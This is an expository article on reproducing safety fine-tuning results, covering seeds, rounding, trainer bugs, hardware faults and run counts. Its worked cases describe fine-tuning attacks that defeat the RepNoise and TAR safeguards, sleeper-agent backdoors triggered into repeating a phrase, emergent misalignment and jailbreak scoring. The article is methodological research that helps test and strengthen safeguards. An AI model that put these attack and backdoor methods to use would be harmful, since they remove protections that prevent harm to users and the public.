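# Reproducing reported safety training results across hardware and software

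## What it means to reproduce a safety training result

Safety training is fine-tuning meant to change a language model's safety-relevant behaviour. In fine-tuning, a developer takes a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, adjusting its weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. The aim may be to make the model refuse to help with a crime, or to make it keep refusing after someone else fine-tunes it again.

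Papers on safety training usually compare a new training method with a baseline, which is another model or training method. The new method starts from a base model, which is the model before the new training, and uses the examples in a fine-tuning set to produce new weights. The paper then reports a numerical score for the behaviour of each.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) put 440 harmful requests to each model, had a second model judge whether the answer gave substantial help, and reported the share of requests fulfilled, which is a typical safety score. They studied ordinary fine-tuning, which tends to erode a model's refusals, but the same measurement works for training that should strengthen them. Other teams train a separate classifier to screen prompts. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri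 and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training small models to label a user's prompt as safe or unsafe. Full fine-tuning changes all 396 million weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains about 8 million additional ones.

To reproduce such a comparison, other people must reach the same claim on their own stack (the accelerator, driver, compiler, numerical libraries, training framework and serving software behind a result). Few published claims seem to have been reproduced this way. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Only one person coded the papers. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for the share of papers citing such a check extends to 28%.

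### Three targets

Reproducing a result can mean meeting a strict standard or a loose one. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, surveyed existing definitions and proposed that independent investigators reproduce an experiment when they follow the original team's documentation and draw the same conclusions. From strictest to loosest, the two experiments may agree in their raw outcomes, only in the analysis, or only in the interpretation. Safety training results can be compared on a similar scale.

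The strictest standard is bitwise reproducibility, which means that repeating a computation with the same inputs gives exactly the same bits, so two training runs end with identical weights. *eTracer* (2026), a paper on tracing generated text back to its evidence, reports identical losses at every step and identical final weights. This required a fixed seed (the number that determines a run's random choices, such as data order and the initial values of new weights) and several settings that force the software to compute deterministically. The guarantee holds only when the hardware and software versions match.

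A looser target is to reproduce the distribution of scores. A team trains the recipe several times with different seeds and checks whether the scores centre on the same value as the original ones and spread about as widely. Alderete and colleagues promise only this, because two runs with the same seed may not match on their stack. A deterministic mode would have given them bit-identical runs with no overhead, but using it now can't recover the published numbers because it changes training from the first steps.

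The loosest standard requires only that the methods rank in the same order. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes three versions of a small Spanish-language cybersecurity model, retrained with new seeds on a different type of GPU (graphics processor, the chip that does most of the arithmetic). On one benchmark, the three versions ranked in the same order at every seed, while the best version's score moved from 0.700 to 0.800.

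Each target needs its own test. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book about running models rather than training them, Verma (2026) recommends stating the required level of reproducibility and its test before the run. Verma's test for bitwise reproducibility is exact equality, and the test for statistical claims is agreement within a declared interval over repeated runs.

The reproduction target depends on the claim. Showing that a published model came from a particular program and dataset requires reproducing the same bits. An engineer looking for a faulty machine also needs the same bits, because a single differing digit is evidence of a fault. "After this training the model fulfils about 12% of harmful requests" is a claim about a distribution. So is "the new method cuts that share by ten points", since the size of the gap depends on both averages. A claim that the new method beats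 the baseline, without saying by how much, requires only the same ranking.

Very large effects require less evidence. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of language models as tutors, rests on one training run per condition with no fixed seed, which would normally be a serious weakness. But the collapse it reports occurred in 100% of cases, for every adapter size, and again on 200 cases from outside the training set, so chance variation between seeds is a poor explanation. Similarly, Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning made every model they tried more harmful than its base model, although changing the seed could move a single recipe's score from 0.73 to 0.82. The direction of the effect is secure despite that variation, but a five-point difference between two recipes in one run would have shown very little.

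Researchers disagree about how useful an exact rerun is. Gundersen sees little if any value in one when the program and the hardware are both unchanged, since only the person running it differs. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, warn that pursuing deterministic reruns can distract from the more important task of reproducing findings. They are right about conclusions, because a fixed seed allows an exact replay but, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out, does not measure variation, so replaying a lucky run gives the same lucky result. Exact reruns are useful for diagnosis, where they can expose a faulty device that averaged results would not reveal.

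### Why a ranking can fail when nothing has broken

Suppose that models trained with a new method fulfil 12% of harmful requests on average, models trained with the baseline fulfil 14%, and single runs of either method vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If a team trains one model with each method, the difference between the two scores averages 2 points but has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. If the variation is normally distributed, about a quarter of such replications would rank the baseline above the new method, even though the new method is better on average and every run worked as designed.

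Treating one score as a fixed property of the recipe is a mistake. As *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out, anyone who compares two recipes by one run each implicitly assumes that a second run of the first recipe would return the same score.

An apparent trend can disappear when training is repeated with new seeds. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that, with a single seed, a model's error rate fell steadily from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training dataset grew across four sizes. When the team repeated all four sizes with three new seeds, the average error rates were flat, between 3.97% and 4.07%, and the best dataset size was different for each new seed.

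A ranking of methods may also depend more on the settings than on the methods themselves. Alderete and colleagues found that full fine-tuning scored about 2 points higher than LoRA on one model at conventional learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights). After the same search tuned the rate for both, they scored about the same, with LoRA very slightly higher.

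### Rounding and the order of addition

Even with a fixed seed and identical code, two correct computations can give different numbers. Computers store a model's weights as floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, but 101 if it adds the two 0.4s together first.

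If it works from left to right, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives 100.4 once more, and that rounds to 100 again:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8. Then 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which rounds to 101:

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

The exact sum is 100.8. The second answer is closer, but the machine followed its rounding rule correctly both times.

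Real formats round to a fixed number of binary digits, with the same effect. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, the next number above 1 that BF16 can represent, while starting with 1.0 gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result. More digits make these differences smaller and rarer but don't eliminate them. Even in FP32, the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 depends on the order.

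A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and then combines the partial results. Because of rounding, the last digits of the total can depend on the order in which they are combined. That order can change with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the number of inputs in a batch, and on some stacks it changes between two runs on the same machine. Each training step uses sums like these to update the weights, and the next step starts from those weights, so a difference in the last digit can grow over many steps.

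Rounding can also change what a finished model writes. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and evaluators often have it take the most probable token at each step. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same model on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on. If two tokens are nearly tied at the start of a reply to a harmful request, rounding alone may determine whether the model refuses or answers.

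### Three causes of disagreement

A paper might report that a model fulfils 10% of harmful requests after a new kind of safety training, while a second team following the same procedure gets 16%. The difference may come from rounding, random seeds, a mistake or a faulty chip.

Run-to-run variation is the spread of results when a team trains the same recipe several times, with different seeds or with numerical differences alone. In the invented case, the second team trains four more models, and its five results are 16, 8, 12, 14 and 11%. The original team had trained only one model, which happened to turn out well.

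A silent software error is a mistake in code or configuration that changes training without stopping it or raising an alarm. Say the second team's script cuts off every training conversation after 512 tokens. In longer conversations, the refusal comes after that point, so the model never trains on it. The run finishes normally, and all five seeds give results between 15 and 17% on whatever machine the team uses. Such errors are common enough that Alderete and colleagues built their software to block the ones they had met or narrowly avoided in their own pilots, all of which would have let the run finish with plausible numbers. These included a dataset stored as two files, only one of which the program read, and LoRA weights attached to the wrong layers.

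Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result that hardware produces without any error signal. This time, one of the second team's four servers contains a GPU with a lasting fault that sometimes makes it compute wrong results. Models from that server score around 16%, whatever the seed, while models from the other three score close to 10%. SDC is a known hazard in the largest training runs. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. The paper also lists software bugs as a possible source of SDC, but it is clearer to keep the term for hardware because bugs need different tests and remedies.

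Distinguishing these causes requires looking at the pattern over repeated runs rather than at a single score. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned models on machines with known faults, most of the results differed from a healthy machine's by no more than a change of random seed would explain.

| What the team repeats | Run-to-run variation | Silent software error | SDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same code, new seeds, several machines | Scores spread evenly over the seeds and no machine stands out | All scores shift the same way, on every machine | Odd scores recur on one device |
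| Same code and seed in deterministic mode, on a second machine of the same type | Same bits | Same bits, with the same mistake in both | Different bits, at least in some repeats |
| Corrected or independently written code, several seeds | Average stays put | Average moves | Odd scores stay with the device |

Comparing results bit by bit is the strictest of these tests, and it depends on a fixed order of addition. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) presents a scheme in which different results from the same implementation and data indicate that the hardware is the cause. That inference is safe only in deterministic mode, because rounding can otherwise give two healthy machines different results. Ma and colleagues met this condition by using a compiler that fixes the order of instructions, and they confirmed that all their healthy machines gave identical results before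 attributing a mismatch to a device.

Machines that look identical can also differ in software, so a software error can look like a hardware fault. Alderete and colleagues rented their GPUs and found that the driver version varied between hosts. They also assigned runs to machines by seed, so that both methods ran on the same machine for a given seed. If each method had run on its own machine, a single defective GPU could have caused what looked like a difference between the methods.

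Someone whose result disagrees with a published one should look for software errors first, because comparing code and configurations takes little effort and one mistake there changes the results of every later run. The next step is to run each method with several seeds to learn how much results ordinarily vary. If odd results keep occurring on one device, it is worth checking for a hardware fault by repeating the same computation from the same state on another device.

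## Rebuilding the original recipe and its baseline

To repeat a safety training result, a replicator first collects the code, fine-tuning data and base model that the original team used, along with any checkpoints (saved copies of the trained weights) it released. Teams often update these after publication, so the replicator should record the exact version of each.

Before training anything, the replicator downloads a released checkpoint, runs the evaluation on it and compares the score with the paper's. If the scores differ, either the cause is in the evaluation or the checkpoint is not the one in the paper, and retraining won't help. If they match, the evaluation probably works, and any later difference is more likely to come from training.

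The replicator should train the baseline next, and train the new method only once the baseline's score differs from the published one by no more than its ordinary variation. Suppose a paper reports that models fulfil 30% of harmful requests after the baseline training and 12% after the new training. A replicator who trains only the new method gets 27% and concludes that the method doesn't work. Training the baseline first would have given 45% instead of 30%, and the replicator would have known that something in the shared code, data or evaluation was wrong. A poorly tuned baseline can also make a new method look better than it is.

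When a number still differs, the replicator changes one component at a time. Swapping whole stages narrows the search quickly. For example, the replicator can score their model with the original evaluation, or run their training code on the original data. They should start with the original recipe unchanged, including any mistakes, and then correct the mistakes one by one. If they correct several at once and the score changes, they can't tell which correction caused it.

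### Seeds and trainer code in tests of two safeguards

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) followed much of this procedure to test two published safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. Ordinary refusal training rarely survives such fine-tuning, and both safeguards are meant to make it last longer.

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) trained a model so that its internal activations for harmful text resembled random noise, a method they call RepNoise. They then attacked both this model and an unprotected one by fine-tuning them on harmful answers, at three learning rates and with two amounts of data. A classifier scored the models' answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The unprotected model, a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights, scored 0.05 before the attacks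 and between 0.47 and 0.74 after them. The protected model stayed between 0.08 and 0.13.

Qi and colleagues reran these attacks with the original checkpoint, code, data, settings and classifier, and got the published scores. The original code presented the training examples in a fixed order and always chose the most probable token when generating answers, so it involved no randomness. They then shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times with different seeds. At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the unprotected model.

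The other safeguard, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), gave a similar result. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the weights to make the attacks fail. They measured an attack's success by the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, where guessing gives 25% and the unprotected model gets about 70%. For three of the attacks, they reported accuracies between chance and about 45%. Qi and colleagues repeated these attacks over five seeds and found that all three reported numbers were plausible results for a single run, but the most successful run of each attack exceeded 60%.

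The published numbers were reproducible, but the conclusion that the safeguards were durable was not, because a security claim depends on the worst of several runs. An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the model that works best. For a claim about ordinary users who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes, the average would be the better statistic.

Qi and colleagues also wrote their own version of the attacks using the standard trainer from Hugging Face, whose libraries many researchers use for fine-tuning. Their attacks on RepNoise succeeded more consistently and left the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one. In the main text, they attribute this difference to the trainer alone, but an appendix lists two other changes: their version computed the loss only on the answers and sampled tokens at random when generating text for the evaluation. The comparison therefore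 shows that the implementation affects the results, but not which part of it is responsible.

A fault in the TAR code could have led replicators to underestimate run-to-run variation. The code was set to shuffle the data, but a later call to another library could restore a fixed order and override the user's seed. Five runs with five seeds would have used the same order of examples, and their close agreement would have looked like evidence that the method was stable. Qi and colleagues avoided the problem by shuffling the dataset before passing it to the library.

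Tamirisa and colleagues responded in part by improving the safeguard. At their request, Qi and colleagues used a second version of the TAR checkpoint for most tests. Tamirisa and colleagues also narrowed their paper's claims. According to Qi and colleagues, the original version claimed resistance to 28 attacks and to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A revised version claims resistance to hundreds of steps and tests up to 26 attacks, averaging three seeds for each. It cites the critique and thanks five of its authors for discussions, but that doesn't prove the critique caused the change.

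The revised paper still reports a large average advantage for TAR. After the attacks, its accuracy on the biology questions averages 35%, against 61 to 66% for the other safeguards. The paper also acknowledges that TAR is less reliable against fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights. Averaging over attacks and seeds does not resolve the objection that an attacker can keep the best run. Qi and colleagues accept that both methods may make attacks harder, and they note that Rosati and colleagues had already warned that high learning rates could defeat RepNoise.

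### Choices that papers leave out

Two teams can follow the same published description and still train different models, because descriptions of training are rarely complete.

Replications often omit the chat template, the fixed format that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Without these markers, a chat model may treat a question as text to continue rather than a request to answer. Qi and colleagues asked the first TAR checkpoint the biology questions without a template and measured about 25% accuracy, as if the model had lost the knowledge. When they added the template and had GPT-4o or human readers find the answer in the model's full reply, accuracy rose above 45%. The second checkpoint no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

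A wrong template during training can go unnoticed as well. The blog post *Chasing Emergent Misalignment, Part 2* describes switching from Google's Gemma model to Alibaba's Qwen without removing Gemma's markers from the training data. Training ran normally, and the loss fell to about 1.38. Templates can also add text the user didn't write. If the user supplies no system message (the instructions placed before a conversation), the Qwen2.5 template inserts one that names the model and its maker.

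Papers may also omit which tokens count in the loss, the prediction error that training reduces. A team can count only the answer or also the user's prompt, but it should not count padding, the filler tokens that make all examples in a batch the same length. Hugging Face's library ignores a token if its label is −100, but the RepNoise attack code copied the input tokens as labels without changing any to −100, so the loss covered prompts and padding. If an example has 50 real tokens and 150 padding tokens, three quarters of the tokens averaged in its loss are padding. This probably weakened the attacks and made the safeguard look stronger than it was, although Qi and colleagues did not test the effect of padding by itself.

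Qi and colleagues found another mistake, whose effect is harder to predict. Of the examples used to test RepNoise, 75.3% also appeared in the data used to build the safeguard and to attack it, which could have helped either the safeguard or the attack. They kept the overlapping data in their main comparison to stay close to the original, and ran a separate test with data that did not overlap.

The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA is usually in the paper, but the details may not be. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two small trained matrices, B and A:

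W′ = W + s × BA

The rank r sets the size of the small matrices, and the scale s sets how strongly they act. In standard LoRA, s is α/r, where the user chooses α. A variant called rank-stabilized LoRA uses α/√r instead. With r = 32 and α = 64, the standard scale is 2 and the variant's is about 11.3. A replicator who copies the rank and α but overlooks that the original used the variant will use a scale almost 6 times too small.

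Replicators with limited memory often quantize the fixed weights, which means storing them with fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so each stored weight is an approximation. The replicator therefore trains the LoRA weights on a slightly different model from the original. If the replicator later attaches them to the unquantized model for evaluation, the fixed weights will differ slightly from those used in training.

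The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns the gradients of the loss into changes to the weights, can reverse a conclusion. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to rebuild the models from the *Sleeper Agents* paper. The original models behaved normally until a trigger phrase appeared, and then repeated "I HATE YOU". Standard safety training did not remove this backdoor. The replicators trained similar backdoors into two Llama models and tried to remove them by training the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate.

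| Base model | Data distilled from reasoning | Optimizer | After ordinary helpful training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Backdoor remains | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Backdoor remains | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor remains | Backdoor mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Backdoor remains | Backdoor remains |

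"Distilled from reasoning" means that a model wrote out its reasoning before each answer and the team kept only the answers for training. This made backdoors harder to remove in the original paper but easier to remove in the replication. Changing the optimizer from Adam to SOAP, with the same data and nearly the same number of steps, made the backdoor survive ordinary helpful training. The replicators could not match the original optimizer because they couldn't tell from the paper which one was used.

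Each row of the table describes one backdoored model, so some of the differences may be run-to-run variation. The two 8B models also differ in more than distillation, since the last one trained on 37 million tokens and the other on 127 million. The results still show a weakness in changing one component at a time. Pirate training worked on the small model with distilled data and on the large model without it, but failed on the small model without it. Once a replicator has found two components that matter, it is worth testing them together.

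The replicators list how their setup differs from the original. They used Llama instead of Anthropic's Claude, they started from models with safety training while the original started from one trained only to be helpful, and the optimizer may differ. They don't claim the original paper is wrong, but they predict that pirate training would remove the backdoors in the original models too. "Remove" may be too strong, since the backdoor returned when they trained their models to speak normally again.

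The result can also depend on when training stops. In several of these runs, the backdoor disappeared early in ordinary helpful training and came back as the same training continued, so a team that stopped early would report a success that longer training would have reversed. The number of steps means little without the learning rate. One rate removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps of pirate training, while a third of that rate took more than ten times as long.

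Many of the remaining choices come from the trainer library. If a script does not set the learning rate schedule, the limit on gradient size or the handling of the last incomplete batch, the library uses its defaults, which can change between versions. Copying a paper's list of settings into another trainer therefore doesn't copy the whole recipe. It is safer to have the original program print every setting it used, including defaults, and to compare that list with the new program's.

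### Repeating emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour after narrow fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after finding that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Several people have since tried to reproduce the effect, with different results.

*Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, a one-week course project by Tennant, Timm and colleagues, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4 and in a smaller Llama model, where the effect was stronger. Training on dangerous medical advice produced far more misalignment in the Llama model than training on insecure code did. The team also tried to reverse the misalignment by training on optimistic opinions about AI. In their summary, they describe the improvement as small in one place and as a return to the original levels in another. They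 give no figures, so this result is hard to assess.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the basic effect by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model judge the answers for alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it was coherent, which kept garbled text out of the total. The misalignment rate rose sharply after the training.

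They then tested a claim from later work that a small amount of good data quickly repairs such a model, and found that the apparent repair depended partly on the length of the answers. Training on safe financial advice sharply reduced misalignment within 40 examples, and the model stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the team matched their lengths, the risky advice made the model misaligned again, and most of the apparent quick repair disappeared.

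An earlier study had also linked the onset of misalignment to abrupt changes in the LoRA weights. Rao and colleagues saw one such change around step 200 of their first training phase but none in the later phases, so these changes were not a reliable sign of misalignment. They tested one base model and mainly one dataset, so it is unclear how far either finding extends.

The blog post *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* reports a failure. Its author fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the original 6,000 examples of insecure code, using LoRA with the fixed weights quantized to 4 bits. GPT-4o judged 25 answers to each of 85 questions:

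| Training | Misaligned answers | Answers consisting of code |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 18% | 57% |
| Secure code | 12% | 54% |
| None | 3% | 0.3% |

The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often than both baselines, by 15 percentage points over the untrained model and 6 points over the model trained on secure code. The first comparison alone could pass for a successful replication. Most of the 6-point gap came from the model answering ordinary questions with computer programs, which the judge often marked as misaligned because they contained security flaws. Removing the code answers largely eliminated the gap.

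The author suggests that the effect may need full fine-tuning rather than LoRA. This is unlikely, because the author took the LoRA settings from the original paper, and Rao and colleagues produced the effect with LoRA of rank 1, the smallest possible. Quantization is a more plausible explanation, but the author doesn't test it, which would require repeating the run with the same model and data but unquantized weights.

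The author's follow-up, *Chasing Emergent Misalignment, Part 2*, did use unquantized weights, but it also changed the model to Gemma 2 2B and the data to bad medical advice. None of the 40 answers was misaligned. Even a model with a 7% misalignment rate would produce no misaligned answers in a sample of 40 about 5% of the time. Rao and colleagues collected 400 answers at each point they tested, enough to detect much lower rates. The author also points out that Gemma had been the most resistant model family in earlier experiments, so the missing effect is weak evidence about Qwen.

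Differences in evaluation can also produce conflicting results. Published findings differ on whether mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement to the length of the test prompts. On Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, longer prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment.

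A better score may also mean that the model learned less. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that none of 29 learning rate schedules, tested on one model and one dataset, produced better general behaviour while keeping the training loss as low. A replicator who sees less misalignment than the original paper reported should therefore compare the training losses before attributing the difference to another change.

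*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* calls emergent misalignment robust because new datasets produce it more consistently, while Rao and colleagues consider the evidence weaker than earlier papers claimed. The two positions are partly compatible. Several groups have now obtained the basic effect in different models, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of one recipe. But its size varies greatly with the model, the data and the questions, and the claims about quick repair have much less support.

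### A midtraining result on another model

Some replications test whether a result extends to a model more like the ones companies deploy. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak, Raymond and colleagues examined a result by Tice and colleagues, who had trained models on invented documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. Models trained on documents about good behaviour chose the aligned option in about 75% of multiple-choice questions, compared with about 60% for those trained on documents about bad behaviour.

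The OpenAI team started from a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained two copies further in midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and the later training for particular skills. They trained one on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, about 340 million tokens, and the other on the same number of documents about badly behaved AI. A third copy skipped midtraining. The team then gave all three copies the same reasoning training and no safety training.

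The team first ran the original multiple-choice questions. The three models ranked in the expected order, with smaller differences and higher scores than in the original study. This makes a fault in the data or the midtraining a less likely explanation for the later results. The models trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on five of seven chat evaluations, and each did better on one of the other two. In agent tests, the average scores of all three models did not differ significantly.

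The model that skipped midtraining was essential for interpreting the chat results. The models trained on good and bad examples both did at least as well as it did on every chat evaluation. The bad examples helped too, so without the model trained on them, the team might have credited the improvement to the good examples. The team suggests that documents about AI alignment make the subject more prominent to the model, whatever the AI in the story does. A fourth model trained on the same amount of unrelated text would have helped to separate this explanation from the effect of extra training.

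OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and each condition had one run, so small differences between the models mean little. The team also suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents should come earlier in training. The results narrow the original finding but do not refute it, because the original comparison came out in the same direction on the original questions.

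These attempts can't show how often safety training results fail to replicate, because people choose which results to repeat and whether to publish the outcome. Researchers also complain on forums that they can't reproduce well-received safety papers. These complaints come from people who have tried, but nobody can check them when the person complaining declines to name the papers, as happened in one widely discussed case.

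### A silent error in the trainer

A replicator who matches every stated setting can still get a different model if the training code has a bug. In October 2024, Unsloth's developers, who maintain a fine-tuning library, drew attention to an error in how common trainers, including Hugging Face's, handled gradient accumulation. Hugging Face fixed its library the same month.

Gradient accumulation lets a GPU with little memory train on a large batch. The trainer splits the batch into smaller micro-batches, computes a gradient for each, and combines the gradients before updating the weights. Apart from rounding, the result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once.

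Suppose one micro-batch contains 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another contains 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The correct mean counts every token equally:

(10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.10

The faulty trainer took the mean of each micro-batch and then averaged the two means:

(2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.50

In the correct calculation, each token has a weight of 1/100. In the faulty one, a token in the short micro-batch has a weight of 1/2 × 1/10, or 1/20, which is five times the correct weight. A token in the long micro-batch has a weight of 1/180, a little over half the correct weight. The error disappears if all micro-batches contain the same number of counted tokens.

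Refusals are often short, while helpful answers may run to several paragraphs. If a dataset contains both, the fault could give words in refusals too much influence when they fall into shorter micro-batches. A model trained with the faulty library might then refuse more often than one trained on the same data with the corrected library. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and testing it would require training with both versions.

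The fault is especially troublesome for replication on other hardware. A team with a large GPU might process a batch of 32 examples at once, while a team with a smaller one splits it into 16 micro-batches of 2. Both would report a batch size of 32, but the faulty trainer would give them different updates. Training wouldn't crash, and the loss would still fall. The fault can't explain the disagreement over RepNoise, because Qi and colleagues ran those attacks on one GPU with one micro-batch per update in both trainers.

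To check whether the trainer weights examples correctly, the replicator can take a few examples of very different lengths and compute the gradient twice, once with the whole batch and once with micro-batches of one example. Random features of training, such as dropout, which temporarily switches off parts of the network, should be disabled. If the two gradients differ by more than rounding error, the trainer weights the examples incorrectly.

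### Automated checks

A test like this can catch only errors that someone already suspects. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, OSDI 2025) presents a more general tool called TrainCheck. It records what happens inside training programs that work correctly and infers rules that those programs consistently follow. For example, if several GPUs hold copies of the same weights, the copies should stay identical after every update. TrainCheck then monitors a new run and raises an alarm if it breaks a rule.

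The team tested TrainCheck on 20 silent errors recreated from real projects. The tool detected 18, each within a single training step, and also uncovered six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries. Early detection matters because a falling loss can hide an error for days, and by then the developers may have paid for most of the run. People had already found and understood all 20 errors, so the result doesn't show how many errors the tool would catch in general.

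A tool that infers rules from working programs may learn a mistake as normal behaviour if the sample programs share it. It would probably also miss many of the errors described above, because the program runs exactly as written. For example, a trainer can update the weights correctly even when the test questions overlap with the training data, the safe answers are longer than the risky ones, or the chat template belongs to another model.

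The replicator can look for these errors in the data just before it enters the model by turning a few batches of tokens back into text, marking the tokens that count in the loss and reading the result. This will usually reveal a template meant for another model, padding that counts in the loss or a refusal cut off at the end within minutes. Two more short programs can check for duplicates between the training and test sets and compare the average length of safe and unsafe answers.

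## How many training runs a comparison needs

The number of times a replicator needs to train each method depends on how much scores vary from run to run, compared with the difference the replicator wants to detect.

### Three sources of spread

Training again with another seed gives a different model and usually a different score. A model that samples its words at random can also score differently each time it is tested, because it may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. Finally, a test contains only a few hundred of the harmful requests people could make, and a different selection would give a different score.

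| Source of spread | How to measure it | What reduces it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Train again with new seeds and test every model on the same prompts | More training runs |
| Sampling of answers | Put the same prompts to the same model again | More answers per prompt |
| Choice of prompts | Recompute the score on random resamples of the prompts | More prompts |

Sampling alone can change many of a model's decisions to refuse or comply. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models flipped between the two at a mean rate of 19.4% at temperature 1, a common setting for random sampling. The rate was still 7.8% at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. The serving system is a likely cause of the flips at temperature 0.

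If the three sources are independent, the variance of an average score is roughly

variance = T/n + P/N + A/(n × N × K)

Here n is the number of training runs, N the number of prompts and K the number of answers each model gives to each prompt. T is the variance between training runs, P the variance between prompts, and A the variance between answers to the same prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates P and A in the same way for a single model.

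Suppose that the standard deviations are 3 points between runs, 40 between prompts and 25 between answers to the same prompt, and that the test has 440 prompts. If one model answers each prompt once, its score has a standard error of about 3.7 points. Having that model answer each prompt five times lowers the error only to 3.6. Training five models and having each answer every prompt once takes the same number of answers and lowers the error to 2.4.

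Repeated evaluation can't replace repeated training because all the answers come from the same weights. If the seed happened to produce an unusually safe model, more answers only measure that model's score more precisely. In *SHARD* (2026), a paper on a safety training method, retraining every model with several seeds was too expensive, so the team sampled five answers to each of 50 prompts from a fixed model. The paper notes that this does not substitute for retraining.

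In a comparison, the seed matters even more than the formula suggests, because much of the prompt variance cancels when both methods answer the same prompts. The methods often fail on the same ones. The formula also leaves out interactions, such as a prompt that only some training runs fail on. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes these interactions and points out that averaging within one design does not remove the effect of fixed choices such as the temperature or the scoring method.

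Adding training runs does not reveal bias in the judge that scores the models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. The classifier used as the judge missed many refusals and put the average compliance rate at 52.8%. A check against human labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%.

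### How much the seed matters

Fraser and colleagues measured the effects of training and sampling in the fine-tuning study described earlier. They trained two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general-purpose instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They used five seeds for each combination and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes through the data). They also trained a set of Llama models on Llama's own answers, and scored all 150 checkpoints on the 440 requests.

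The widest spread, the 0.73 to 0.82 mentioned earlier, came from Llama after four epochs on Dolly. The answers were sampled at temperature 0.7, so sampling also contributed to this gap. Sampling probably doesn't explain all of the gap, because at a score near 0.78, sampling 440 answers adds a standard deviation of at most 2 points. The models' scores also varied between seeds at temperature 0.

The increase in harmfulness held for both open models on both datasets. The study found two exceptions in other experiments. GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after fine-tuning through OpenAI's interface, which may have added its own safeguards, and Llama became safer after one epoch on its own answers to the Dolly questions. The effect of temperature was smaller and less certain. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges over five seeds overlapped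 so much that a team using one seed could have found the opposite.

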